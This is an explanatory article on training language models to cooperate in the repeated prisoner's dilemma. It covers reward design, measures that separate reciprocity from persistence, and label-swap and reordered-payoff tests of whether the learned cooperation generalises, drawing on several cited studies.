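# Testing whether cooperation learned by language models generalises beyond training conditions

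## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how a language model is trained on it

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better when neither betrays than when both do. Economists and biologists have used it for decades to study how cooperation can arise between self-interested parties. More recently, researchers have begun to use it to train language models, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time and underlie programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can make a model cooperate round after round with the partner it met in training. It is harder to find out whether the same model would cooperate with another partner, under differently worded rules, or in another game.

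### A single round

Two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the points for each combination, with the row player's points first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns one more point either way, so a player who wants points and expects no further rounds should defect. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

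Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small language model with these payoffs. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, used the same payoffs to compare five small open models with human players. Other numbers also work, as long as exploiting a cooperator gives the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. Many studies use 5 where this table has 4.

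### Why repetition changes the answer

In the repeated game, after each round another round follows with probability *w*, and otherwise the game ends. Suppose the other player uses tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying your move from the previous round.

If you always cooperate, you collect 3 points in every round that takes place. The expected total is 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − *w*). If you always defect, you collect 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation pays more when

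3/(1 − *w*) > 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying through by (1 − *w*) gives 3 > 4 − 3*w*, so the condition is *w* > 1/3.

With these payoffs, defecting now and then against tit-for-tat never beats the better of steady cooperation and steady defection. Your own defection always gains you 1 point, and the other player's defection always loses you 3 (3 falls to 0, or 4 falls to 1). Tit-for-tat answers each of your defections with one of its own in the next round, which is played with probability *w*. Each defection therefore changes your expected total by 1 − 3*w* points, whichever round it comes in, which is a loss when *w* is above 1/3. At *w* = 0.9, where a game lasts ten rounds on average, steady cooperation earns an expected 30 points and steady defection 13. At *w* = 0.2, defection is better, with 4.25 points to cooperation's 3.75.

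The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the 4 is replaced with a 5, as in the game in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), the same kind of calculation gives a threshold of 2/3. That paper uses *w* for the probability that the game ends rather than continues, so its *w* of 0.1 is a *w* of 0.9 here.

The first of the calculation's two assumptions is that the opponent reciprocates. Cooperating is a good strategy only against some opponents. Against a player who always cooperates, defecting earns 4 points every round, and against a player who always defects, cooperating earns one point less per round than defecting.

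The other assumption is that nobody knows when the game will end. If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it. If both foresee that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Actual models do not reliably play this way. Pal and colleagues told five large models, none of them fine-tuned for the game, that it would last exactly ten rounds. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and no model defected earlier.

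### Five named strategies

The table lists five simple strategies that come up often. Its last four columns give each strategy's next move, C for cooperate or D for defect, after each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Strategy | Rule | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only you defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate whatever happens | C | C | C | C |
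| Always defect | Defect whatever happens | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for good | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperate first; repeat your last move if it earned 3 or 4, change it if it earned 0 or 1 | C | D | D | C |

Always defect is the only strategy that opens with a defection. The other four open with cooperation and, as the "both cooperated" column shows, cooperate again after any round in which both players cooperated. Two players who each use any of these four will therefore cooperate until the game ends, and an observer cannot tell from the record of the game which of the four either player was using.

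### How a language model plays

A language model plays the game by continuing a piece of text, called the prompt. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. They turned the payoff table into written rules. A program joined these rules to a record of the rounds so far and a question about the next move, then sent the whole text to the model. The model answered with a single token (a word or fragment of a word) that stood for one of the two moves. The program then added both players' moves and scores to the record and sent the longer prompt for the next round. Each game lasted ten rounds.

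The model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, stay the same throughout such a game. Only the text in the prompt changes between rounds, so the model's next move can depend on an opponent's past defection only if the prompt includes it.

The experimenter chooses how many past rounds to include in the prompt. Tennant and colleagues included only one. Their prompt describes a game with "another agent A", labels the two moves action1 and action2, prints the payoff table, and then gives in one sentence each player's previous move and points. It ends with the question of which action would achieve the highest possible score. The researchers left out the words "cooperate", "defect" and "prisoner's dilemma" to avoid answers memorised from the many discussions of the game in the model's original training text. The prompt also doesn't mention whether another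 round will follow, so nothing in the text corresponds to the calculation with *w*. Gao and Raffo instead listed every earlier round of a 100-round game, most recent first, with the moves labelled Blue and Yellow.

An experimenter can describe in the prompt a round that never took place and record the model's response, because the model has no memory of its own to check the description against. In their main experiment, Pal and colleagues wrote each of the four possible outcomes of an invented previous round into otherwise identical prompts and asked each model for its next move fifty times per outcome.

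### How training changes the moves

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make some continuations of a prompt more likely and others less likely. There are two main ways to fine-tune a model on a game.

In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies examples that pair a prompt containing the game and its history with the move the model ought to make. Training raises the probability of that move after that prompt. To teach tit-for-tat, the researcher would use the word for cooperating as the answer whenever the other player has just cooperated, and the word for defecting whenever the other player has just defected. The points affect training only as text in the prompt. The model learns to imitate the examples, whether they are good or bad.

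Reinforcement learning needs no examples of correct moves. The model plays, a program scores each move with a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded moves more likely. Tennant and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that keeps each update small, and added a penalty for drifting far from the original model's outputs. They trained the version of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In the runs against tit-for-tat, it trained for 1,000 episodes, each a batch of five plays followed by an update. The model lost 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted action words.

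The most obvious reward is the game's own points, but when trained on those points against tit-for-tat, the model learned to defect. This is probably because the reward for each move was only that round's payoff, which leaves out the 3 points that a defection loses one round later. Within a single round, defecting always earns one point more than cooperating. To obtain cooperation, Tennant and colleagues changed the reward, for instance to the sum of both players' points. Whether reinforcement learning on the prisoner's dilemma trains a model to cooperate therefore depends on the reward.

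Either kind of training needs a lot of computing resources if it changes every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, one of 2,000 by 64 and one of 64 by 2,000, and adds a scaled copy of their product to the original. Training then has to set only 256,000 numbers instead of four million. The 64 is the "rank". Tennant and colleagues used this rank and trained about 5% as many parameters as the original model has. The addition affects the model's output on every prompt unless someone switches it off, so the change in behaviour may be large and may extend beyond the game.

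### One record of play, several possible rules

Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models in Gao and Raffo's comparison, shows the difficulty even without fine-tuning. It cooperated in all 100 rounds against a fixed partner and finished with 300 points. A cooperator gets 3 points if its partner also cooperates and none otherwise, so the partner must have cooperated every time too. A tit-for-tat player, a player who always cooperates, and a program that prints "B" (the cooperative move) whatever the prompt contains would all have produced the same record.

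Training can also leave it unclear which rule a model has learned. Once a model cooperates steadily with a tit-for-tat partner, the partner does the same, and nearly every prompt reports mutual cooperation. Tennant and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each episode from a randomly chosen previous round, so that their model also encountered defections. But varying the history still leaves the wording, action labels and payoff table fixed. A model that does well under those conditions may have learned to reciprocate, to cooperate unconditionally, or to associate one of the two action words with a particular pattern of text. These rules earn the same reward wherever they lead to the same move. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something that training held constant and see whether the moves change.

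There are good reasons to expect either result. Tennant and colleagues suggest why cooperation might generalise. A language model has already learned a great deal from text before it plays the game, including words that describe similar actions in many different settings. Training it through language might therefore change something more central than its response to one prompt, and a model rewarded for cooperating might learn a general principle that applies to other games. They present this as a possibility to test, and cite early results from text-instructed agents in video games as a sign that learned behaviour can carry across environments.

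The opposite expectation has experimental support, though not from cooperation games. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, used reinforcement learning to train several small models to move around a simple grid world and do household tasks described in text. They wrote the same information in four formats: one with line breaks between the parts, one with the parts in a different order, one with tags resembling computer code, and one in ordinary prose. Two of the models, trained only on the first format, succeeded in more than 90% of household tasks in that format, compared with at most 45% before training. Their performance fell markedly in the other formats. Aissi and colleagues call this "prompt overfitting", meaning that a model earns significantly more reward with the wording it was trained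 on than with another wording that contains the same information.

The largest model tested had seven billion parameters, and finding the right object in a kitchen is not much like deciding whether to trust someone. Still, the finding means we can't assume that a model that has mastered a task in one wording can do it in another. It also suggests that both expectations could be partly right. A fine-tuned model might keep cooperating when the payoffs change but stop when the action words change.

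## Measuring reciprocity and telling it apart from other habits

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model against a tit-for-tat partner until it cooperates in nearly every round. The training prompts all have the same layout: the rules, the payoff table, the model's own last move and, at the very end, the other player's last move. The word action1 always means cooperate and action2 always means defect. At least five different rules could produce the model's behaviour:

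- Prefer one action label. The model answers action1 because that word earned rewards, whatever it stands for.
- Cooperate unconditionally. The model works out which move is the cooperative one and plays it with everybody.
- Repeat its own last move. Once the model has cooperated it goes on cooperating, and after a defection it would go on defecting.
- Copy the word at a fixed place in the prompt. In this layout the last action word is always the other player's last move, so a model that copies it plays tit-for-tat without keeping track of who did what.
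- Reciprocate. The model finds the other player's last move, wherever it stands, and makes its own cooperation depend on it.

After a round in which both players cooperated, all five rules produce action1. Random starting rounds like those Tennant and colleagues used would reveal some of the differences between the rules during training, but copying and reciprocating would still produce the same answer to every prompt in the training layout.

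The table shows what each rule predicts for each change the experimenter makes. In the label swap, which follows a round of mutual cooperation, the experimenter exchanges the two words everywhere in the prompt, including the history. The model faces the defecting opponent in a new game and cooperates in the first round.

| Rule | Labels swapped | Opponent always defects | Fabricated round in which only one player defected | Layout reordered | New game |
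|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer one label | Gives the same word, so now defects | Keeps cooperating | Cooperates, whoever defected | No change | Gives the same word if it is on offer, whatever it means |
| Cooperate unconditionally | Cooperates, using the other word | Keeps cooperating | Cooperates, whoever defected | No change | Cooperates with everybody |
| Repeat own last move | Cooperates, using the other word | Keeps cooperating | Defects only if it was the defector | No change | Repeats its own last move |
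| Copy a fixed place | Cooperates, using the other word | Defects from round two | Defects only if the other player defected | Copies whatever word now stands there | Copies an action word from that place, if there is one |
| Reciprocate | Cooperates, using the other word | Defects from round two | Defects only if the other player defected | No change | Makes cooperation depend on the other player |

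Playing a model against a defecting opponent narrows down which rule it follows but doesn't identify it. A model that keeps cooperating could be following any of three rules, and one that starts defecting could be copying or reciprocating. Three of the other tests are enough to separate all five rules. Swapping the labels identifies a label preference, fabricating a round identifies a model that repeats itself, and changing the layout separates copying from reciprocating.

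Swapping action1 and action2 is a stronger test than replacing them with two unfamiliar words, because we can't predict what a model that prefers action1 will choose when action1 isn't on offer. A new layout reveals whether the model copies the word in a particular place only if it puts a different word there. For example, reversing the order in which the two players' moves are listed works after a round in which their moves differed, but not after mutual cooperation, when the copied word would stay the same.

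Results from a new game are the hardest to interpret. A model that reciprocated in training may defect in the new game because it learned a narrower rule than its training behaviour suggested, or because it did not identify which of the new moves counts as cooperating.

Real models may not follow any of these rules exactly. A model might mostly reciprocate but lean towards one label, or repeat itself nine times out of ten. Researchers therefore need measures of how closely a model follows each rule, as well as pass-or-fail tests.

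### The response profile

The response profile consists of the model's four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each probability has a two-letter subscript that gives the model's own last move, then the other player's. For example, p_CD is the probability that the model cooperates after it cooperated and the other player defected.

To find the effect of the other player's move, hold the model's own move fixed. If the model cooperated last time, the other player's cooperation changes its probability of cooperating by p_CC − p_CD. If the model defected last time, the change is p_DC − p_DD. Reciprocity is the average of the two:

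reciprocity = (p_CC + p_DC − p_CD − p_DD)/2.

Persistence, the tendency to repeat one's own last move, comes from the same calculation with the players exchanged. With the other player's move held fixed, the model's own past cooperation changes the probability by p_CC − p_DC or by p_CD − p_DD, and the average is

persistence = (p_CC + p_CD − p_DC − p_DD)/2.

A third quantity, matching, compares rounds in which the two players made the same move with rounds in which they made different ones:

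matching = (p_CC + p_DD − p_CD − p_DC)/2.

Reciprocity, persistence and matching can each range from −1 to 1. For tit-for-tat, which cooperates exactly when the other player has just cooperated, reciprocity is (1 + 1 − 0 − 0)/2 = 1, persistence is (1 + 0 − 1 − 0)/2 = 0 and matching is (1 + 0 − 0 − 1)/2 = 0. The table shows the results for other simple strategies.

| Strategy | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
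|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat own last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Always cooperate and always defect both score zero on all three contrasts, so telling them apart also requires the average of the four probabilities, which is 1 for always cooperate and 0 for always defect. The average and the three contrasts together contain all the information in the profile.

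There are two ways to estimate the four probabilities. One is to let the model play and count its moves after each outcome. Some outcomes may hardly ever occur, however. For example, two players who always cooperate provide no information about p_CD, p_DC or p_DD. The other way is to write each outcome into the prompt and ask for the next move many times, as Pal and colleagues did. This gives the same number of answers for each outcome, but a model may treat an invented history differently from one it has played. With fifty independent answers per outcome, the sampling error on each contrast is at most about ±0.14 (a 95% interval), so if the measured reciprocity is 0.1, the true value could easily be zero.

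Measuring the profile doesn't replace the label and layout tests. A model that prefers action1 has the same profile as always cooperate if action1 means cooperate, and a model that copies the last action word in the prompt has the same profile as tit-for-tat if that word is the other player's move. To rule out these habits, an experimenter has to measure the profile again after swapping the labels and reordering the prompt.

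### Why a simpler index can mislead

Many readers would measure reciprocity more directly, as the model's cooperation rate in all rounds after the other player cooperated minus its rate in all rounds after the other player defected. This pooled index ignores what the model itself did in the previous round.

Suppose a hypothetical model repeats its own last move 90% of the time, whatever the other player does, and its opponent plays tit-for-tat. The opponent's last move is then a copy of the model's move from two rounds ago. If the opponent has just cooperated, the model cooperated two rounds ago, and it cooperates now if it has since repeated itself twice or switched twice. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the opponent has just defected, the model defected two rounds ago, and it cooperates now only if it has switched exactly once since then, which has a probability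 of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The model's response profile is p_CC = p_CD = 0.9 and p_DC = p_DD = 0.1, so it repeats its own last move 90% of the time, whatever its partner did. This gives a reciprocity of 0 and a persistence of 0.8. The pooled index against tit-for-tat is nevertheless 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which looks like strong reciprocity. The whole index arises because tit-for-tat copies the model's moves and the model tends to repeat them.

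A formula shows how much of the index is contamination. Let *a* be the share of rounds after the opponent's cooperation in which the model's own last move was also to cooperate, and let *b* be the corresponding share after the opponent's defection. Then

pooled index = reciprocity + (*a* − *b*) × persistence + (*a* + *b* − 1) × matching.

In the illustration *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, so the index is 0 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.64. Against an opponent that flips a coin every round, *a* and *b* would be equal, and the same model would have an index of 0. The pooled index therefore depends on the opponent as well as the model, and is most misleading when the opponent imitates the model or is a copy of it.

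### Persistence and reciprocity in five commercial models

Researchers have measured these quantities mainly in models not fine-tuned for cooperation. The results are baselines that a fine-tuned model has to differ from, since they show what a model may already do before any cooperation training.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had each of five commercial models play 2,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. In the prompt, they framed the game as a criminal interrogation, called the moves Option A and Option B, and asked the model to keep its total penalty low. They also announced the number of rounds and gave each player a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. They varied the language of the prompt and multiplied all the penalties by a constant, from 0.01 to 1,000.

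Han and colleagues then calculated the three contrasts from the rounds the models had played. The last row of the table gives results for a sixth model, which they put in an appendix because its provider marked that version as a preview, so others may not be able to test it again.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
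| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.17 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

Persistence exceeded reciprocity in all five main models. The margin was about 0.05 for Claude, 0.50 for Grok and 0.84 for Qwen. Claude's 95% interval just excludes zero when the researchers group matched games together. Reciprocity was positive in four of the five models, meaning that they cooperated more after their partner had cooperated, with their own last move held fixed. It was slightly negative in Qwen.

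Han and colleagues also warn against comparing only the two outcomes in which the players' moves differed. The difference p_CD − p_DC equals persistence minus reciprocity, so it can be positive even for a model that reciprocates. It is positive for Claude, whose reciprocity is well above zero, because Claude's persistence is slightly larger. A reader might mistake a positive value for a sign that a model punishes cooperation, because the value for tit-for-tat is −1.

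Some of the persistence in the table may come from pooling different games. For example, a model could always cooperate in half its games and always defect in the other half, without reacting to anything within a game. Its measured persistence across the pooled games would still be 1, because each move would match the previous one in the same game.

The personas created a milder version of this problem, most clearly in Qwen, which cooperated in 7% of rounds when told it was cooperative and in 80% when told it was selfish. The researchers suggest that the crime story leaves it unclear whether cooperating means helping the accomplice or the interrogator. A player who ignored the history and cooperated at random at those two rates would show a persistence of about 0.54 in the combined data, which is most of Qwen's 0.75.

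The other models are harder to judge. Claude made the same move in all ten rounds in only 9% of its games, compared with about 60% for Grok and Qwen, where persistence was much higher. But a truly persistent player would also make ten identical moves. Separating the explanations would require testing the same persona and prompt after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, which is easiest to do with fabricated rounds.

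The experiment mainly tested whether the size of the penalties matters. It mattered for every model, although in standard game theory it shouldn't, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best move unchanged. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across the ten scales, and Grok mostly defected when the penalties were smallest. The difference already appeared in the opening round, before Grok had any history to respond to. Claude's rate varied much less, between 37% and 45%. The effect of the personas also depended on the scale. When told that it was selfish, Claude cooperated 22 percentage points more often at the two smallest scales and 21 points less often at the larger ones.

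A researcher who fine-tunes a model at one payoff size and tests it at another could therefore mistake the model's pre-existing sensitivity to payoff size for a failure to generalise. Testing the model at both sizes before fine-tuning would guard against this.

Matching each game to the nearest named strategy worked less well than using the three numbers. Han and colleagues compared every ten-round record with always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. Most records fitted none of the four exactly, so a small neural network trained on artificial games chose the closest strategy for those. The network assigned 95% of the tit-for-tat labels. The games it labelled this way were closer to tit-for-tat than to the other three strategies, which is weak evidence that a model was following it.

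### The pooled index across 25 models

The widest comparison is in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which calculated the pooled index for 25 models over ten games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. Four of the games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the others included public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against one another, themselves and scripted strategies. The other nine, all frontier models, played only against the scripted strategies, once per strategy in each game. The labels for the players' choices came from six pairs of neutral letters chosen at random, so a preference for one letter is unlikely to explain a high cooperation rate.

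The table gives eight of the 25 results. The percentages show how often each model cooperated after its opponent's last move.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Pooled index (points) | Affonso's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 | Strict reciprocator |
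| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 63.4 | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 48.9 | Moderate reciprocator |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 27.9 | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 | Unconditional defector |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 | Anti-reciprocator |

The models differed substantially. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, and its opponent's last move had almost no effect on its choice. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated somewhat more often after a defection than after cooperation.

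The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 look like tit-for-tat, the strategy Affonso compares it to. A model that simply repeated its own last move 97% of the time could also reach an index of 88 points against a tit-for-tat opponent, and the scripted opponents included tit-for-tat and others that copy. Two other results in the same paper make this explanation unlikely. Opus 4.6 cooperated in every opening round but in only 71% of second rounds, a much larger drop than a 97% repetition rate would produce. And in the standard prisoner's dilemma, the frontier Claude models always cooperated with a script that always cooperates, but cooperated much less with one that always defects. A model that opened with cooperation and then repeated itself would have kept cooperating with both. So Opus 4.6 does respond to its opponent, though the 88-point index doesn't separate the effect of those responses from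 the effect of habit.

Affonso's categories are less reliable than the percentages they are based on. He defines a strict reciprocator as a model that cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% of the time after defection. If the second figure is below 3%, he calls the model a grudge-holder and likens its play to grim trigger. But a perfect tit-for-tat player would also count as a grudge-holder, because it always cooperates after cooperation and never after defection. GPT-4.1 cooperates 1.5% of the time after defection, so it also meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but the results table lists it as a strict reciprocator.

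No choice of thresholds would solve the problem, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only after a round in which the player defected and the other player cooperated. In the next round, tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger defects. The pooled index combines these cases with those that follow mutual cooperation, so it loses the information needed to distinguish a forgiving player from an unforgiving one.

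Pooling ten games adds further uncertainty. If both players cooperate often in one game and rarely in another, the index for the combined data will be positive even when neither player reacts to the other.

Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both studies, with a pooled index of 0.63 in one and a reciprocity of 0.24 in the other. The choice of measure explains only part of this gap. The reciprocity and persistence contrasts that Han and colleagues report for the model sum to about 0.53, which is the highest its pooled index could be against any opponent. The rest of the gap must come from the games, the prompts or the personas. A published reciprocity score for a model is therefore a poor baseline for a fine-tuned version tested with a different prompt.

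### Generous and extortionate partners

Another way to avoid confusing reciprocity with persistence is to compare the model's behaviour over whole games against two kinds of partner. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used scripted partners that cooperate with a set probability after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The generous partners use probabilities that sustain mutual cooperation, while the extortionate ones profit from a player who keeps cooperating. Each kind had a strong and a mild version, and every model played fifty games of thirty rounds against each partner.

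The main measure, regime discrimination, is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. A model that always cooperates, always defects or only repeats its own last move would score about zero, because its moves would not depend on the partner. A clearly positive score therefore shows that the partner's behaviour affects the model's. It doesn't identify the rule the model follows, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift all cooperate less with a partner who keeps defecting.

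Jung and colleagues also report how far cooperation falls after a betrayal, calculated as p_CC − p_CD. This equals reciprocity plus matching, so persistence cancels out here too. All three of those strategies score 1 because the measure ignores what the model does after its own defections. It can therefore detect retaliation, but not whether the model later forgives.

The five models were small, with seven to twelve billion parameters. Three were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Their discrimination scores were 0.53 for Qwen3-8B, 0.33 for a small DeepSeek model and 0.02 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, an average of 0.29. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, were ordinary instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests and answer directly. Their average was −0.03. Llama cooperated more with extortionate partners than with generous ones, and it was 28 percentage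 points more likely to cooperate after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Gemma's cooperation fell by 14 points after exploitation.

A model like Llama tends to keep cooperating after a partner exploits it, which leaves it open to more exploitation. Jung and colleagues call this reluctance to retaliate "passive compliance". Such a model could look like a good partner if judged only by its cooperation rate. If further training raised that rate but not the model's discrimination score, the training would not have taught it reciprocity.

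The same two models did better in a separate experiment, where each game lasted a single round against a stranger and the prompt gave the stranger's public score, from −5 to 5, with a short record of past moves that matched it. A model cannot show persistence in this test because it has no earlier move of its own to repeat. The instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, compared with 53 points for the reasoning models. The instruction-tuned models' near-zero discrimination in the repeated game therefore does not mean they were unable to use another player's record. They may have failed to infer from thirty rounds of moves what the prompt gave directly as a score.

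Small changes in wording also affected results in the repeated game. Jung and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt as a reminder that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. This raised Qwen3-8B's discrimination from 0.53 to 0.80, with no training and no change in the payoffs. The reminder did not improve results for the instruction-tuned model they tried it on. If a researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and measured a discrimination of 0.80 using a prompt with a similar sentence, the training might have contributed nothing. To find out, the researcher would need the original model's score on the same prompt.

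## New action labels and new games for a model trained on one prompt

Most of the models discussed so far had no training in cooperation, but Tennant and colleagues trained one on a single prompt. They then changed the action labels, the payoffs and the wording to test how much of the trained behaviour would carry over. The behaviour carried over to two unfamiliar labels but broke down when the researchers kept the training labels and swapped their meanings.

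### Four rewards and what each one favours

The model was Google's small Gemma 2 from 2024, introduced earlier. During training, action1 always meant cooperate and action2 always meant defect. In one set of runs the opponent played tit-for-tat, and in another two language models trained against each other. The researchers ran every experiment with five random seeds, the numbers that set the random parts of training, and averaged the results. They left out runs in which the model never learned to give a permitted answer, about one in six of the early runs.

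Tennant and colleagues chose action1 and action2 as the action labels because these gave the most stable training and the most consistent behaviour. They had also tried A and B, X and Y, 0 and 1, and random strings of characters.

They compared four rewards. In the table, *r* is the model's own points in a round and *s* is the other player's. The third and fourth columns give the change in reward if the model defects instead of cooperating, counting only the current round.

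| Reward | Formula | Defecting after the other cooperated | Defecting after the other defected | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | *r* | +1 | +1 | Always defect |
| Penalty | −3 for defecting after the other player cooperated, otherwise 0 | −3 | 0 | Any rule that cooperates after cooperation |
| Joint points | *r* + *s* | −2 | −2 | Always cooperate |
| Points plus penalty | *r* − 3 for defecting after the other player cooperated, otherwise *r* | −2 | +1 | Tit-for-tat |

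The paper calls the penalty "Deontological", after the ethics of duty, and the joint-points reward "Utilitarian". The −2 for joint points comes from the payoff table. When the model defects instead of cooperating, the two players' total falls from 6 to 4 if the other player cooperates, and from 4 to 2 if the other player defects.

Only the points-plus-penalty reward makes tit-for-tat better than every other rule. The joint-points reward favours unconditional cooperation, so we shouldn't expect it to produce reciprocity. Under the penalty alone, tit-for-tat and always cooperate both earn the maximum of zero, so a model has no reason to prefer either move after a defection.

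Against tit-for-tat, the model rewarded for its own points learned to defect, and the model rewarded for joint points learned mutual cooperation. The model trained with a penalty almost entirely stopped defecting against cooperators. It also learned to favour cooperation in general, which its reward did not require.

The points-plus-penalty model cooperated about half the time and avoided defecting against a cooperator. This fits tit-for-tat well. Each episode began from a random previous round. Two tit-for-tat players who start this way keep cooperating if both had cooperated, keep defecting if both had defected, and take turns cooperating if only one had cooperated. On average, each cooperates in half the rounds.

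Training two models against each other gave similar results, with slightly more defection under the joint-points and points-plus-penalty rewards. The researchers also changed the reward halfway through training, from the model's own points to either the penalty or joint points. These models reached a lower level of cooperation during training than models trained on the penalty or joint points throughout, but played much like them in later tests. This suggests that further training could largely undo a habit of defecting, although a model that had only switched from favouring action2 to favouring action1 would have produced the same result.

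An appendix charts additional training runs against opponents that always cooperate, always defect or choose at random. The paper doesn't discuss their results, and its generalisation tests cover only models trained against tit-for-tat or another language model. Judging by the formulas, the choice of opponent could matter a good deal under the penalty reward. Against a constant defector, the penalty can apply only to the first move of an episode, when the random starting round may contain a cooperative move. A model trained against a constant cooperator gets almost no practice in responding to defection. A random opponent gives equal practice in responding to cooperation and defection.

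### Unfamiliar labels and swapped labels

For the main tests, each trained model played ten episodes of five rounds against a random opponent. Every episode again started from a random previous round. The prompt kept its training format, but action3 now meant cooperate and action4 meant defect. The models behaved much as they had in the same tests with the original labels.

This seems to rule out a simple preference for the word action1, but not a preference for the lower-numbered action, because the new labels keep the numerical order of the old ones. A model that had learned to choose the lower number would choose action1 in training and action3 in the test, and would appear to cooperate both times. The test would have been better with labels that have no obvious order, or with action4 as the cooperative move.

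The swap test kept the original words but reversed their meanings, so action2 meant cooperate and action1 meant defect in both the history and the payoff table. The model rewarded for its own points looked very moral because it still chose action2. The models trained on the more cooperative rewards looked less moral. Tennant and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a meaning for each word and could not reason with those meanings reversed.

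Of the five rival rules, only a preference for one label predicts this change.

The habit came from training, not from anything peculiar to the word action2. When the researchers swapped the meanings of action1 and action2 from the start of training, the model still learned to defect nearly 100% of the time, now by choosing action1. They ran this check only with the own-points reward.

### Reordering the payoff table

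Tennant and colleagues also reordered the rows and columns of the payoff table while keeping action3 as cooperate and action4 as defect. The results differed significantly only when they reversed both the rows and the columns. In that case, the model trained on its own points chose the cooperative label as often as it had chosen the defecting one before. It looked more cooperative on the paper's moral measures than the penalty-trained and joint-points models.

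The table compares this model's usual move in each test with three rules that would all have produced defection in training. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Prompt | Pick the higher-numbered label | Pick the label of the bottom row | Read the payoffs and defect | Own-points model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | D | D | D | D |
| New labels | D | D | D | D |
| Training labels, swapped meanings | C | D | D | C |
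| New labels, reversed columns | D | D | D | D |
| New labels, reversed rows | D | C | D | D |
| New labels, reversed rows and columns | D | C | D | C |

None of the three rules matches the last column throughout. Tennant and colleagues note that the label at the bottom left of the table meant defect in training and means cooperate in the fully reversed table. They suggest that the models may have attached meaning to the order of the labels. But the bottom-left position can't fully explain the results, because the cooperative label is also at the bottom left when only the rows are swapped, and the model's moves did not change significantly in that test.

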